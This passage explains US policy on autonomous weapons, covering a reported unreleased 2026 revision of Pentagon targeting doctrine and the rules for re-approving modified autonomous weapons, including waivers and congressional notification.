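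Some of the relevant guidance may not be public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision of joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon has not released. According to the report, the revision describes future AI systems that would initiate actions while people monitor them.

The repaired weapon may also need fresh approval. Under the directive, many autonomous weapons need the agreement of three senior officials before they enter service. A modified version needs it again if its algorithms, or the countermeasures its owner expects, have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A small patch might not require new approval, but a new recognition model or a form of attack that nobody had planned for might well require it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military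 need. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as listed in AGORA.
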